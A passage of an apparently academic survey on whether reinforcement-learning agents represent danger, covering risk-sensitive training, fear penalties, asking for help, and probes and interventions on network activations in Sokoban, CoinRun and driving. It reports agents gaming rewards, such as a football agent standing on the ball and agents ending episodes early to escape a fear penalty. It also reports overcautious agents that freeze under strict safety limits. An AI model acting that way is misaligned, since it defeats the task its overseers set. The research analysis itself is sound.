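where m is the target return minus the estimate, and 1[m < 0] equals 1 if m is negative and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.1, an estimate that is too high costs 0.9 per unit of error and one that is too low costs 0.1. The estimate therefore settles near the bad end, where about a tenth of the outcomes lie below it.

A network with 32 evenly spaced quantiles would ideally place three at −10 and 29 at 10 on the ice. On the sheltered path, it would place all 32 at 8. The averages are almost the same, 8.1 and 8, but the quantiles distinguish the gamble from the safe state.

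An agent can learn these quantiles without using them to avoid risk. If it compares actions by the average of their quantiles, as many such agents do, it is as indifferent between the ice and the path as an agent with ordinary Q-values. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety penalty to the training loss to address this. The penalty depends on how far the average of the worst 10 or 5 per cent of safety-violation costs exceeds a limit.

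The simulated robot had to reach as many goals as possible while avoiding obstacles and restricted areas. Over 100 test episodes, it reached 239 goals with plain quantile learning, 329 with a penalty on the average violation cost, and 448 with a penalty on the worst costs. Neither penalty measurably reduced the average violation cost, even though the paper's abstract claims fewer collisions. That cost was 0.05 with plain quantile learning, 0.06 with the average-cost penalty and 0.05 with the worst-cost penalty, each with a standard deviation of 0.01.

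As written, the penalty also uses violation costs that the program has already recorded, which don't change with the network's current estimates. It is hard to see how minimising this penalty would steer the robot away from obstacles, so the extra goals may have another cause.

Even if an agent estimates the quantiles perfectly, they describe only reward. In Geibel and Wysotzki's chemical plant, the agent would still need a separate failure signal to tell an explosion from a poor yield.

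### Changing the attitude to risk

The football agent of Mankowitz and colleagues uses an algorithm called SARiCoS (Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills). It maximises

P(r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T ≥ β),

the probability that the total reward by the final step T reaches a threshold β. To make this an ordinary learning problem, Mankowitz and colleagues add the reward collected so far, w, to the state. They then replace the rewards with a single one at the end, equal to 1 if w has reached β and 0 otherwise. The expected return of this new problem is the probability of success.

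The agent needs w because the same situation can call for different actions. Suppose the target is 10 points, and the last move offers either 1 point for certain or a 30 per cent chance of 5. With 9 points, the agent should take the certain point. With 6, only the gamble can reach the target. An agent that maximises its expected return gambles in both cases, since the gamble is worth 1.5 points on average.

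Mankowitz and colleagues tested SARiCoS in a simulated football game between a striker and a goalkeeper, with a limit of 150 time steps. The striker could move to the ball, shoot, or dribble, and it learned how hard to kick the ball when dribbling. When it started 1–0 down, it dribbled fast and averaged 74 goals in 100 episodes, though the keeper took the ball 21 times. When it started 1–0 up, it dribbled slowly until its reward passed the threshold, then stood on the ball. It scored about once in 100 episodes, and time ran out in 90 of them. Mankowitz and colleagues call this time-wasting and count it as a complex human behaviour that the agent learned by itself.

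The experiment gives weak support for that reading. Mankowitz and colleagues designed the rewards by hand, with small rewards for moving to the ball and for dribbling far from the goal, and a further reward while the team was ahead, so an agent could earn reward by standing on the ball. In the losing scenario, an agent trained on the expected return also ended up standing on the ball, and it scored fewer than two goals in 100 episodes. Mankowitz and colleagues treat its behaviour as a failure to escape a local optimum. They report no expected-return agent for the winning scenario, so the threshold may not have caused the time-wasting there.

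An agent that changes tactics with the score is changing its attitude to risk, whatever the cause, and it can do this without estimating risk any better. For example, a car might overtake whenever it puts the chance of a collision below 1 per cent, and estimate 0.1 per cent for a manoeuvre whose true risk is 5 per cent. Halving its tolerance to 0.5 per cent would make it more cautious in general, but it would still attempt this manoeuvre. Correcting the estimate would stop it without any change in tolerance.

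The other methods also combine an estimate of danger with an attitude toward it. In intrinsic fear, F is the estimate and λ is the attitude. For a safety critic, the attitude is mainly the limit on acceptable risk. To show that SARiCoS also improves estimation, a researcher would have to compare the predicted chance of reaching the threshold with how often the agent reaches it. Mankowitz and colleagues report goals, rewards and episode lengths, which can't show whether estimation improved.

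### The cost of learning from experience

Most of these methods need failures to learn from. Even the most successful agent in the pen task dropped the pen 4,626 times during training, which is acceptable only in a simulator. Rare accidents are even harder to learn from. A delivery robot that injures someone once in 10,000 trips would need an average of 10,000 trips to produce a single example.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that common exploration methods do nothing to avoid accidents, since they pick actions at random or treat unexplored actions as promising. The paper asks whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about them. One of its suggestions is that a small set of demonstrations could replace some of the exploration.

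*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) describes an approach close to the book's. It is based on how young animals can learn to fear a threat from a parent's reaction, without encountering the threat themselves. The agent must reach a goal in a simulated environment called Sidewalk, where some states end the episode without any penalty. Before training the agent, the researchers recorded 38 short sequences in which an agent approaches such a state and 38 in which it doesn't. A network with an external memory learned to tell the two kinds apart. While the agent trains, the network compares the agent's last three views with the stored examples, and the agent receives a penalty if their similarity to the dangerous examples exceeds a threshold.

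Episodes lasted an average of 115 out of a possible 150 steps without fear, 129 with a threshold of 0.25, 135 with 0.60 and 108 with 0.95. The agent therefore seems to have avoided some early deaths at the two lower thresholds. But it almost never reached the goal. Its average reward was 0.001 or less at every setting, compared with 0.77 for an earlier method that had a known optimal policy to imitate. These figures don't support the abstract's description of an agent that can solve such environments. The longer episodes are weak evidence too, because an agent that stood still would last all 150 steps.

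In an earlier version of the method, which learned from single images instead of sequences, the fear penalty backfired. It applied constantly, taking away about 30 points per episode, so the best way to stop it was to end the episode early. Episodes fell to 61 steps, roughly half their length without the penalty.

The demonstrations help the agent avoid some deaths, but only because someone already knows where the danger is. The agent would not recognize a hazard as dangerous if it resembled none of the 38 examples.

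### When everything looks dangerous

Agents that learn from their own accidents can overgeneralize from them. Mani and colleagues trained DQNs on small grid islands, where the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into the water. After some early drownings, the agent gave low Q-values to every square, including inland ones, so it could no longer tell risky squares from harmless ones. It stayed safe, but only moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out.

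When the researchers gave the agent the true distance to the nearest water as an extra input, it learned low values for squares next to the water and high values for those further away, and eventually found the best route. It had previously spread the penalty over the whole island, but knowing the distance allowed it to connect the penalty with the shore. The agent was given the correct distances in this test, whereas SRPL has to learn its distances from the same accidents that cause the problem.

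The island agent makes the opposite error to the player in Adventure Seeker, but in both cases the agent's own caution deprives it of the experience it needs to keep its estimates accurate. The island agent collects no evidence that most of the island is dry once it stays near the start, and the player collects no fresh evidence that the edge is deadly once it stays away from it.

Resetting parts of an agent's training can weaken the influence of early experience, but on the islands it caused many more drownings and improved performance little. Stricter safety limits make the overcaution worse. In the pen task, CPO dropped the pen less often as Mani and colleagues lowered the permitted failure cost, but at a limit of 0.01 it learned to keep the hand still. They therefore used 0.1 in their main pen experiments, with and without SRPL, so the results don't show whether SRPL would get the hand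 moving at 0.01.

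## Can awareness of risk be inferred from behaviour alone?

An agent's value estimates are often unavailable, because a company may not release them and many agents keep only their policy after training. An observer can still see whether the agent acts decisively, whether it plays safe or gambles, and when it hands a decision to someone else. But an agent might do any of these things whether or not it registers risk.

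### Decisive and undecided agents

Huang and colleagues counted a state as critical if the agent's action probabilities had low entropy, meaning the agent was decisive there. In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that language-model agents that answer questions using a search engine were instead less decisive in critical states.

At each step, such an agent writes a search query, opens a web page, summarises what it has found or gives its final answer. To measure how critical a state is, Shen and colleagues had the agent choose its action there several times. After each choice, the agent finished the task by always writing its most probable next words, so that only the choice under test could vary. The criticality of the state is the standard deviation of the final rewards:

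C(s) = std of R(s,a), with a drawn from π(·|s),

where R(s,a) is the reward at the end of a run that continues from s with action a.

They estimated this for 294 states from 70 questions. In more than half of the states, choosing again made almost no difference to the reward. In about 10 per cent, the standard deviation of the reward was above 0.4 (the maximum is 0.5 if a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0). Choosing search terms and web pages tended to matter more than writing summaries and final answers. Entropy was significantly higher in the critical states (p = 0.002). The effect size implies that a random critical state would have higher entropy than a random uncritical one about 71 per cent of the time.

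The two findings are compatible because the researchers trained their agents differently. Huang and colleagues' agent earned a bonus for acting randomly, so being decisive paid off only where its choice affected the return. Shen and colleagues' agents earned no such bonus. They could write a routine summary in much the same way every time, even though little depended on it, and their choices varied where several searches looked promising but led to different answers. The table gives the entropy one would expect from each kind of agent.

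| Situation | Agent rewarded for randomness | Language-model agent without that reward |
|---|---|---|
| Little depends on the action | High | High or low |
| Much depends on the action, and the agent strongly prefers one | Low | Low |
| Much depends on the action, but the agent can't tell which is better | High | High |

Part of Shen and colleagues' correlation also follows from how they define criticality. Like Spielberg and Azaria's policy-weighted variance, their measure includes only actions the agent might take, so criticality tends to fall with entropy as the agent settles on one action. In the earlier bridge example, criticality and entropy are both zero for an agent that always crosses safely, however bad a fall would be.

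This matters most when an agent is confidently wrong. Shen and colleagues asked agents for the spouse of the performer of a Rosanne Cash song. An agent trained with a standard method read that "Crowell and Cash married in 1979" and answered Rodney Crowell. An agent trained with CARL searched again and found that Cash had married John Leventhal in 1995. If the first agent answers Crowell every time, its entropy and criticality at that point are both zero, even though one more search would have changed the result. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method works less well than the standard one in such cases.

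Entropy is still a useful guide to where training will help. CARL tries alternative actions mainly in high-entropy states and trains the model only on those choices. For a four-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score for overlap with the correct answers from 57.0 to 58.4. When Shen and colleagues chose the states at random instead, the score was 56.2.

Low entropy is therefore evidence of high estimated stakes only if training rewarded the agent for randomness, and even then the agent may have exploited quirks of the simulator. High entropy in such an agent may mean that little is at stake or that the agent can't tell good actions from bad ones. Without that reward, entropy measures indecision, which coincides with high stakes if the agent is competent enough to consider the right options and those options lead to different outcomes. An entropy threshold set for one agent may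 also be wrong for another. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, for example, entropy fell quickly under the standard training method and kept rising under CARL.

### Caution and desperation

An agent that becomes cautious near a disaster does not necessarily know that the disaster is close. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) shows that maximising the expected return can by itself produce this caution, and that in other circumstances it produces desperate gambles.

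In Chen's model, the state is a single number, such as the money a gambler has left, and reaching zero means permanent ruin. The agent chooses between a safe action, which changes the number by a fixed amount, and a risky one, which raises it with some probability and lowers it otherwise. The reward at each step is the change in the number, with a penalty for ruin. The agent receives no separate reward or penalty for choosing the risky action.

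In one example, the safe action adds 1. The risky action adds 24 with probability 0.65 and subtracts 30 otherwise, an average gain of 5.1. The best policy still plays safe in the 30 states nearest ruin, where a single loss would cause ruin. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent far from ruin can expect about 5.1/0.05 = 102 from future play. A ruined agent would lose these gains and also incur the penalty of 100.

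In another example, both actions lose on average. The safe action subtracts 16, while the risky one adds 30 with probability 0.4 and subtracts 50 otherwise, for an average loss of 18. Ruin is certain eventually, yet the best policy gambles in the 16 states nearest to it. If the agent has 10 left and the penalty for ruin is 100,000, the safe action brings ruin at once, with a penalty of 95,000 after one step of discounting. If the agent gambles and wins, it has 40, and even playing safe from there would delay ruin by three steps, reducing the discounted penalty to about 81,500. The gamble therefore lowers the average discounted penalty to about 89,600, which far outweighs its slightly larger expected loss. Chen found gambling next to ruin in all 69 versions of this declining problem.

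The agent can also appear to dislike losses. Chen compares how far V falls after a loss with how far it rises after a win. If wins and losses are the same size and the agent's position tends to improve, this ratio approaches 1/z far from ruin, where z is the solution between 0 and 1 of

β(pz + (1 − p)/z) = 1.

Here β is the discount factor and p is the probability of winning. With β = 0.95 and p = 0.65, the ratio is 2.14. Psychologists have estimated that people weigh losses about 2.25 times as heavily as gains, and they often attribute this to a preference. Chen's agent has no such preference, and the ratio comes entirely from the possibility of ruin.

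An agent trained by ordinary Q-learning, with no prior knowledge of how the environment works, learned both the caution and the gambling. It takes ruin into account because ruin lowers the action values it compares. But it has no separate estimate of danger, and its behaviour gives no reason to infer one. Nor does the time-wasting of the football agent trained with SARiCoS, since its rewards might explain that behaviour.

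An observer also can't assume that a cautious agent is aware of risk or that a reckless one is unaware of it. In the declining problem, an agent that considered only the next reward would always take the safe action, because that action has the smaller immediate loss. Near ruin, this agent would look prudent, while the far-sighted agent would look reckless. Chen's model has only two actions and one dimension, and Chen didn't test agents with neural networks. The results therefore show what plain maximisation can produce, but not how often it explains the behaviour of larger agents.

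### Paying to take control

Behaviour reveals more about the stakes if the agent has to pay to act. Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy-MDPs*, add a "lazy" action to a task, which leaves the decision to a default policy. (MDP stands for Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning task.) Every other action costs the agent a fee η. Jacq and colleagues define the lazy-gap as

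G(s) = max Q(s,a) − Σ π₀(a|s) Q(s,a),

where π₀ is the default policy and the action values include any fees that the agent will pay later. They prove that the best policy takes control only where G(s) is greater than η.

If the default policy acts at random, the lazy-gap is the familiar gap between the highest action value and the mean. With a fee of 1, and ignoring later fees, the agent would take control on the bridge but not in the field, so its behaviour would distinguish the two places, unlike an ordinary agent's. But it would also leave the default policy in control on the slope, because taking control indicates criticality (how much the choice of action matters) rather than danger.

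Jacq and colleagues tested the idea in a grid where the agent had to cross three rivers by bridge. The default policy was perfect on land and random on the bridges, and the agent learned to take control only on the bridges. In a second grid, the agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure, and the default policy was random everywhere. As the penalty for taking control rose, the agent took control in fewer states, until it did so only to pass between rooms or to reach the treasure. In the Atari game Breakout, the agent took control just before the ball reached the paddle. In Bowling, it took control while aiming and stopped once the ball was rolling.

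The agents often lost little by acting so rarely. They earned up to almost 100 per cent of a standard agent's score in Gravitar while controlling less than 10 per cent of the steps, and 80 per cent in Zaxxon while controlling less than 30 per cent. These figures are averages over only three training runs. *Timing is Everything* (2022) describes a related method in which the agent learns separately when to act and how to act.

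The choice to take control depends on the default policy and the fee as well as the stakes. If the default always crosses the bridge safely, the lazy-gap there is zero, and the agent has no reason to take control even though a wrong step would still be fatal. In a version of the treasure task with a small reward placed as a distraction, a fee of 0.03 helped the agent keep exploring and find the treasure, but at 0.05 it never took control. An agent can also learn to take control whenever it sees a bridge, just as the robot learned to turn away from white lines.

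### Asking for help

An agent may ask for help without recognising that it can't handle a situation safely. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent asks without any information about the stakes. It faces a series of inputs and, for each one, either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Every action has some probability μ of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent aims to avoid catastrophe over the whole series nearly as often as the mentor would, but it never observes μ.

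The agent asks at random from time to time. It also asks when the current input is too far from all the earlier ones for which the mentor recommended the action that it is about to take. This is sensible because Plaut and colleagues assume that advice carries over between similar inputs:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′),

where m(x) is the mentor's action for input x and L is a constant. If the agent reuses advice from a nearby input, the extra risk is therefore small.

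Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, any agent that asks the mentor on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would always avoid one. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn, their agent's shortfall and its rate of asking both approach zero. The guaranteed decline can be very slow. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the upper bound on the rate of asking after T steps is T^(−1/(4n+2)), where n is the number of input dimensions. After a million steps, the bound is 0.1 for one dimension and 0.72 for ten.

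The agent never observes μ, so the stakes don't affect when it asks for help. Given the same inputs and advice, it would ask at the same moments whether a mistake would scratch a car's paint or kill a passenger. Except for those it makes at random, its requests show only that an input is unfamiliar. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also proposes an agent that asks for help in unfamiliar situations, in environments where some errors can't be repaired.

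Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested requests for help in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing otherwise. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent ignored it and kept heading right. They then let the agent ask an expert which action to take next. The expert was a second agent trained with the coin in random places.

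Five rules, including one based on entropy, triggered a request for help when the agent's action probabilities indicated uncertainty. All five improved the results over 1,000 test levels, with no significant difference between them. But the agent rarely asked for help near the misplaced coin. It asked mostly at the far wall, after it had missed the coin. Asking equally often at random moments worked significantly better than any of the five rules, probably because some of the help then came earlier. An agent can therefore benefit from asking for help without recognising when it needs it.

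Trinh and colleagues then trained two programs on the altered levels to decide when the agent should ask. One received the screen image and asked 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received the agent's internal features and asked 6.1 per cent of the time when the coin was present and 13.4 per cent when it was absent, mostly near ledges, where the coin often lay. Both programs scored far higher than every other method, so their scores alone wouldn't have shown that one responded to the coin and the other to ledges.

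### Separating stakes from appearance

In CoinRun's training levels, the coin and the far wall always appeared together, so a good score couldn't show which one the agent was heading for. A dangerous state's appearance and its consequences are usually just as hard to separate. A stronger test of awareness would change a state's consequences without changing its appearance, and then do the reverse.

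Researchers could run such a test with the robot on its raised platform. They could let it watch them hang a safety net below one edge, then bring it back to that edge from an angle where it can't see the net. The edge looks the same as before, but a fall is now harmless. At another edge, they could replace the white line with a green one and leave the drop visible. As a control, they could paint a green line across the middle of the platform, where the robot can't fall. The table shows what three kinds of robot would do.

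| Change | Habit of avoiding white lines | Caution about anything unfamiliar | Estimate of the harm from a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden net below a white-lined edge | Turns away | Behaves as before | Is willing to cross |
| Green line at a real edge | Walks over the edge | Slows down or asks for help | Turns away |
| Green line in the middle | Walks on | Slows down or asks for help | Walks on |

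The green line in the middle matters as a control because a robot like Plaut and colleagues' agent would be just as careful there as at the green edge, which would show that its caution at the edge was not a response to the risk.

The robot also needs some way to find out about the net. If nothing it has observed distinguishes the edge with the net from the others, it can't treat them differently, however well it estimates danger. For the same reason, a robot that responds only to its current camera image can't pass this part of the test, even if its critic is accurate on every ordinary platform. The researchers should also record the robot's first approach, before it can fall into the net and learn from it. Psychologists take a similar precaution in tests of habit called outcome devaluation. They train a rat to press a lever for food, make the food unappealing by pairing it with illness,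 and then check whether the rat still presses the lever when no food arrives. A rat that presses as often as before is acting from habit.

In another version of the test, based on Chen's model, an experimenter could keep the agent's distance from ruin the same, tell it whether its position will tend to improve or decline, and see whether it switches between caution and gambling. An agent that plays safe near ruin out of habit would still do so when told its position will tend to decline. Chen studied the two conditions separately and left experiments that vary the trend to future work.

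CoinRun comes fairly close to such a test, and the agent behaved as habit predicts, heading for the wall although the coin was no longer there. But the experiment concerned a missed reward, not a danger, and the agent had never had a chance to learn that the coin could be anywhere else. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent trained to maximise its average return can still learn the wrong goal even when training includes examples that distinguish it from the intended one, if those examples are sufficiently rare. Training to minimise the largest shortfall from the best possible return avoids the problem in theory. In the paper's experiments, agents trained this way were more robust but sometimes still pursued the wrong goal.

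A fair test would therefore train the robot on some platforms where white lines and dangerous drops don't coincide, then test it on changes it has not encountered in training. If it trained with nets, for example, the researchers could lower the platform almost to the ground or attach the robot to a safety line. A robot that had only learned a second habit, about nets, would fail these tests. No finite number of tests can rule out that the robot has learned a long list of separate habits, but this becomes less plausible with each new change it handles correctly on the first attempt.

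## Do agents' internal activations carry information about danger?

When behavioural tests are inconclusive, researchers with access to an agent's neural network can look for more direct evidence in its activations. These are the numbers the network's units produce when it processes an observation.

### Probes and their controls

Researchers often start with a linear probe, a simple model that predicts some property from the activations. To look for danger, they run the agent for many episodes without changing it and record the activations of one layer at every step. They label each step 1 if the agent fails within, say, the next 20 steps, and 0 otherwise. The probe's estimate of the probability of failure is

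p = σ(w·g + b), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

where g is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·g multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until the probe gives the correct labels as high a probability as possible. The researchers then test it on new episodes, because neighbouring steps of the same episode are too alike for a fair test.

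Suppose the robot on the raised platform has a network layer with two units, and training gives w = (3, −1) and b = −2. In the dry middle of the platform the activations are (0.1, 0.5), so the total is −2.2 and p is 0.10. On oil near the edge they are (1.2, 0.2), so the total is 1.4 and p is 0.80.

A probe's accurate predictions of danger are, on their own, weak evidence that the agent itself assesses danger. The danger may be obvious from the observation, as when a white line marks the edge, and a probe could find that line even in a layer that only passed on the camera image. If the agent has no memory, its activations can't contain anything about its surroundings that is missing from the current observation, so at most the network has made the information easier to read. A large probe may also calculate the danger itself, even if the agent never does.

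Three controls help with these problems. Researchers can train the same probe on the raw observation, and if it does equally well, the network has added nothing. They can train it on the activations of an untrained network, because even random weights may make some properties easier to read. They can also shuffle the labels so that they are unrelated to danger. A probe that fits the shuffled labels just as well is flexible enough to learn almost anything, so its success with the real labels is weak evidence about the agent.

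A probe can pass all these controls even if the agent doesn't use the information about danger in its activations. A stronger test is to alter the activations and watch what the agent does. If the robot's later layers use the direction w, adding it in the middle of a dry platform should make the robot slow down or turn back, and removing it near an edge should make the robot less likely to do either. Researchers also need to add random directions of the same size for comparison, since any large disturbance may change an agent's behaviour.

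### Planned moves in Sokoban

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) combined probes with this kind of intervention. They studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The agent can't pull boxes, so one wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable. It has no explicit model of the game for trying out moves in advance, but its network runs three rounds of computation before each move. Each of the network's three layers holds 32 activations for every square.

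Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. There are five possible answers, the four directions and "never". The probe calculates a score for each answer k,

l_k = w_k·g,

and picks the answer with the highest score. A probe that reads only a square's own 32 activations has 5 × 32 = 160 weights, which leaves little room for memorising.

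They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from a separate set of levels. Probes on the activations did far better than probes on the raw board. When the probes could also read the eight surrounding squares, the raw-board probes improved considerably, but the activation probes hardly improved. The agent's plans for a square are therefore mostly readable at that square, even though they depend on boxes and walls elsewhere. A linear probe can't work out such a plan from the contents of one square, so the network must have computed most of it.

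When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, its decoded plan also predicted its later actions increasingly well over those steps. During training, the probes became more accurate as the agent became better at using such pauses to solve extra levels.

To test whether the plans drive behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at each square on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the direction that leads along it. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The route was the agent's own path in half of the levels and a box's path in the other half. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, over 200 levels of each kind.

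| Route | Vectors added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | From trained probes | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's path | Random | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's path | From trained probes | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's path | Random | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Some of these results would be easy to overrate without the random vectors for comparison. In layer 1, for instance, random vectors sent the box the long way in almost a third of the levels. Their success also varied greatly between sets, possibly because some disturbances on the short route are enough to make the agent avoid it. The trained vectors worked much more consistently, and the plan decoded after the intervention usually showed the new route too, which is strong evidence that the agent uses its plans.

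This is evidence of foresight, but the probes only show where the agent will go, not whether it represents a push as one that would ruin the puzzle. The closest case is a set of levels in which a target lies at the entrance to a corridor, next to a box. Pushing the box onto that target looks like progress, but it blocks the corridor and leaves another box out of reach. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long and three when it was 14 squares long. In several levels with the longest corridors, the decoded plan began with the fatal push and changed after it had grown backwards from the far end of the corridor to the entrance.

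The agent may have dropped the fatal push because it registered that the push was fatal, or because its route to the far box ran through the entrance. To tell which, a researcher could use a Sokoban solver to label positions as solvable or lost, then train a probe on those labels. If the probe passed the controls, the researcher could add its "lost" direction to the activations for a harmless push and see whether the agent avoided that push.

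### Explicit plans and hidden ones

Some agents plan explicitly, such as MuZero, which searches through imagined sequences of moves in a learned model of its environment before it acts. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) compared how well different agents' actions in Sokoban can be predicted from their internal computations. They trained a neural network to predict an agent's next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, the network was right 40 per cent of the time when given only the current state and action, and 87 per cent of the time when also given the sequence that MuZero's search had visited most.

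Hidden activations improved predictions only moderately for two agents without explicit plans. One had the same kind of network as Bush and colleagues' agent, and the other, IMPALA, was an ordinary agent that shows no sign of planning. Chung and colleagues offer two explanations for the improvement. The activations may contain plans, or they may represent the current state in a form that is easier to learn from. Bush and colleagues' later interventions support the first explanation for their kind of agent. The second is more likely for IMPALA, so better predictions from activations don't prove that an agent looks ahead.

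Chung and colleagues also painted one empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The activations of the two agents without explicit plans didn't help. The researchers suggest that these agents ignored the square because it didn't affect their reward. A danger that the reward leaves out may be missing from the activations for the same reason. For example, if a delivery robot isn't penalised for frightening dogs, its network may not keep track of them.

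Explicit plans have a related weakness, since they can look safe when the agent's model of the world is missing a hazard. A supervisor who reads that a car plans to cross a junction in three seconds can check whether the light is red. But if the car's model leaves out cyclists, the supervisor may not see that the car is about to hit one.

### Hazards in CoinRun

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined an agent that plays CoinRun, where it must avoid enemies and spinning buzzsaws to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward, so the agent's estimate of V is roughly its estimated probability of finishing the level, slightly reduced for delay. A low V therefore indicates danger more directly than in most tasks.

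They traced V back to objects on the screen using a method called integrated gradients. If A(x) is the list of activations in one layer for image x, and F is the rest of the network that turns them into V, each activation's contribution is

A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα,

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. In effect, the method turns all the activations up from zero to their actual values and measures how strongly V responds to each one along the way. The contributions add up to V(x) − F(0). Suppose F(0) is 0.90 and V is 0.86. The total of −0.04 might consist of 0.03 from a coin and −0.07 from a buzzsaw. Hilton and colleagues call positive contributions good news and negative ones bad news.

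Grouping the activations into a few features showed that separate features responded to coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. Coins usually raised V, while buzzsaws and enemies lowered it. V once dropped from 94 to 85 per cent for a single step, mainly because the network had mistaken the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. The error was too brief to affect the agent's behaviour.

To check that the agent relied on these features, the researchers edited the network to remove one at a time. If v is the direction of the buzzsaw feature, the next layer received

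g − (v·g / ‖v‖²) v

instead of g, so that it could no longer respond to anything along v. They tested each version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent failed because of each kind of obstacle.

| Agent | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 |
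| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made collisions with buzzsaws about 34 times as common without measurably damaging the agent's other skills, so the agent must use the feature to avoid them. But the edited agent still did much better than the original agent did when the buzzsaws were invisible, so the network has other ways of detecting them. Hilton and colleagues could remove at most about half of the agent's ability to detect buzzsaws without harming it in other ways. If removing one feature doesn't change an agent's behaviour, the agent may still be responding to the hazard through another part of the network.

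A buzzsaw feature could still resemble the robot's white-line detector. The feature responds to an object that usually brings failure, and it might respond the same way to a buzzsaw behind a wall. V combines evidence about different hazards, so it is a better candidate for a representation of danger. But V and the action probabilities are separate outputs of the network's last layer. The edit changed an earlier layer that feeds both, so it doesn't show that the agent uses V to choose actions. The edit should also have raised V near buzzsaws, even though the agent had become worse at avoiding them.

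This agent has no memory, which limits what it can register. In one failure, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw from view, and the agent jumped too far to the right. By the time the buzzsaw reappeared, the agent could no longer avoid it.

The range of training levels also matters. When Hilton and colleagues trained an agent on only 100 levels, V rose smoothly during each level, and the features behind it responded to irrelevant background objects. The agent seemed to have memorised how long each level lasted, so its V could be accurate on familiar levels without tracking hazards. It finished more than 99.9 per cent of its training levels but only about 62 per cent of new ones.

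### Critical states in a taxi agent

If an agent handled critical states in a special part of its network, a supervisor could watch that part. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, looked for differences in how an agent's network handles critical and non-critical states. The agent drives a simulated taxi and has to deliver passengers without running out of fuel. They used a program called a model checker to list the 206 states relevant to completing two jobs under the agent's policy. They called a state critical if its highest and lowest Q-values differed by at least 100, which gave 22 critical states and 184 non-critical ones.

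Gross and Spieker built one graph for critical states and another for non-critical states. Each neuron is a point, and the strength of the link between two neurons is the correlation between their activations. An algorithm then divided the neurons into communities that were strongly linked internally. The communities for critical and non-critical states overlapped by about 93 per cent, and Gross and Spieker conclude that largely the same regions of the network process both. Modularity, a measure of how clearly a graph divides into communities, was also similar, at 0.25 for critical states and 0.23 for the others.

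Despite the overlap, the network must distinguish the two groups in some form, because the researchers took the labels from its own Q-values. The graphs can also miss a very clear signal. For example, a neuron whose activation is always 5 in critical states and always 0 elsewhere would identify critical states perfectly, but its activation doesn't vary within either group, so it would have no meaningful correlation with any other neuron in either graph.

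It is also hard to judge whether 93 per cent is high or low. Correlations based on 22 states are noisy, so two graphs may differ by chance. Gross and Spieker don't report a baseline for this, such as the overlap across many random splits of the 206 states into groups of 22 and 184. Their other comparison in the taxi task, between the states for completing one job and those for completing two, gave a 97 per cent overlap, and one of those groups had only 12 states.

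### Early warnings from a driving agent

*Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a probe could warn of a driving agent's failures before they happen. The researchers used three existing driving networks, DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD, unchanged. Each network keeps separate internal representations of other road users, the car itself, and the road. The researchers ran the networks on 220 simulated routes and recorded collisions, missed red lights and stop signs, and departures from the route. They trained the probe to detect whether a failure would occur within two seconds, using 132 routes for training, 44 for tuning and 44 for testing.

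The probe gives each element, such as a nearby pedestrian, a linear score ℓ. It uses different weights for road users, the car and the road, and combines the N scores into one:

r = σ(τ log((1/N) Σ exp(ℓ/τ))),

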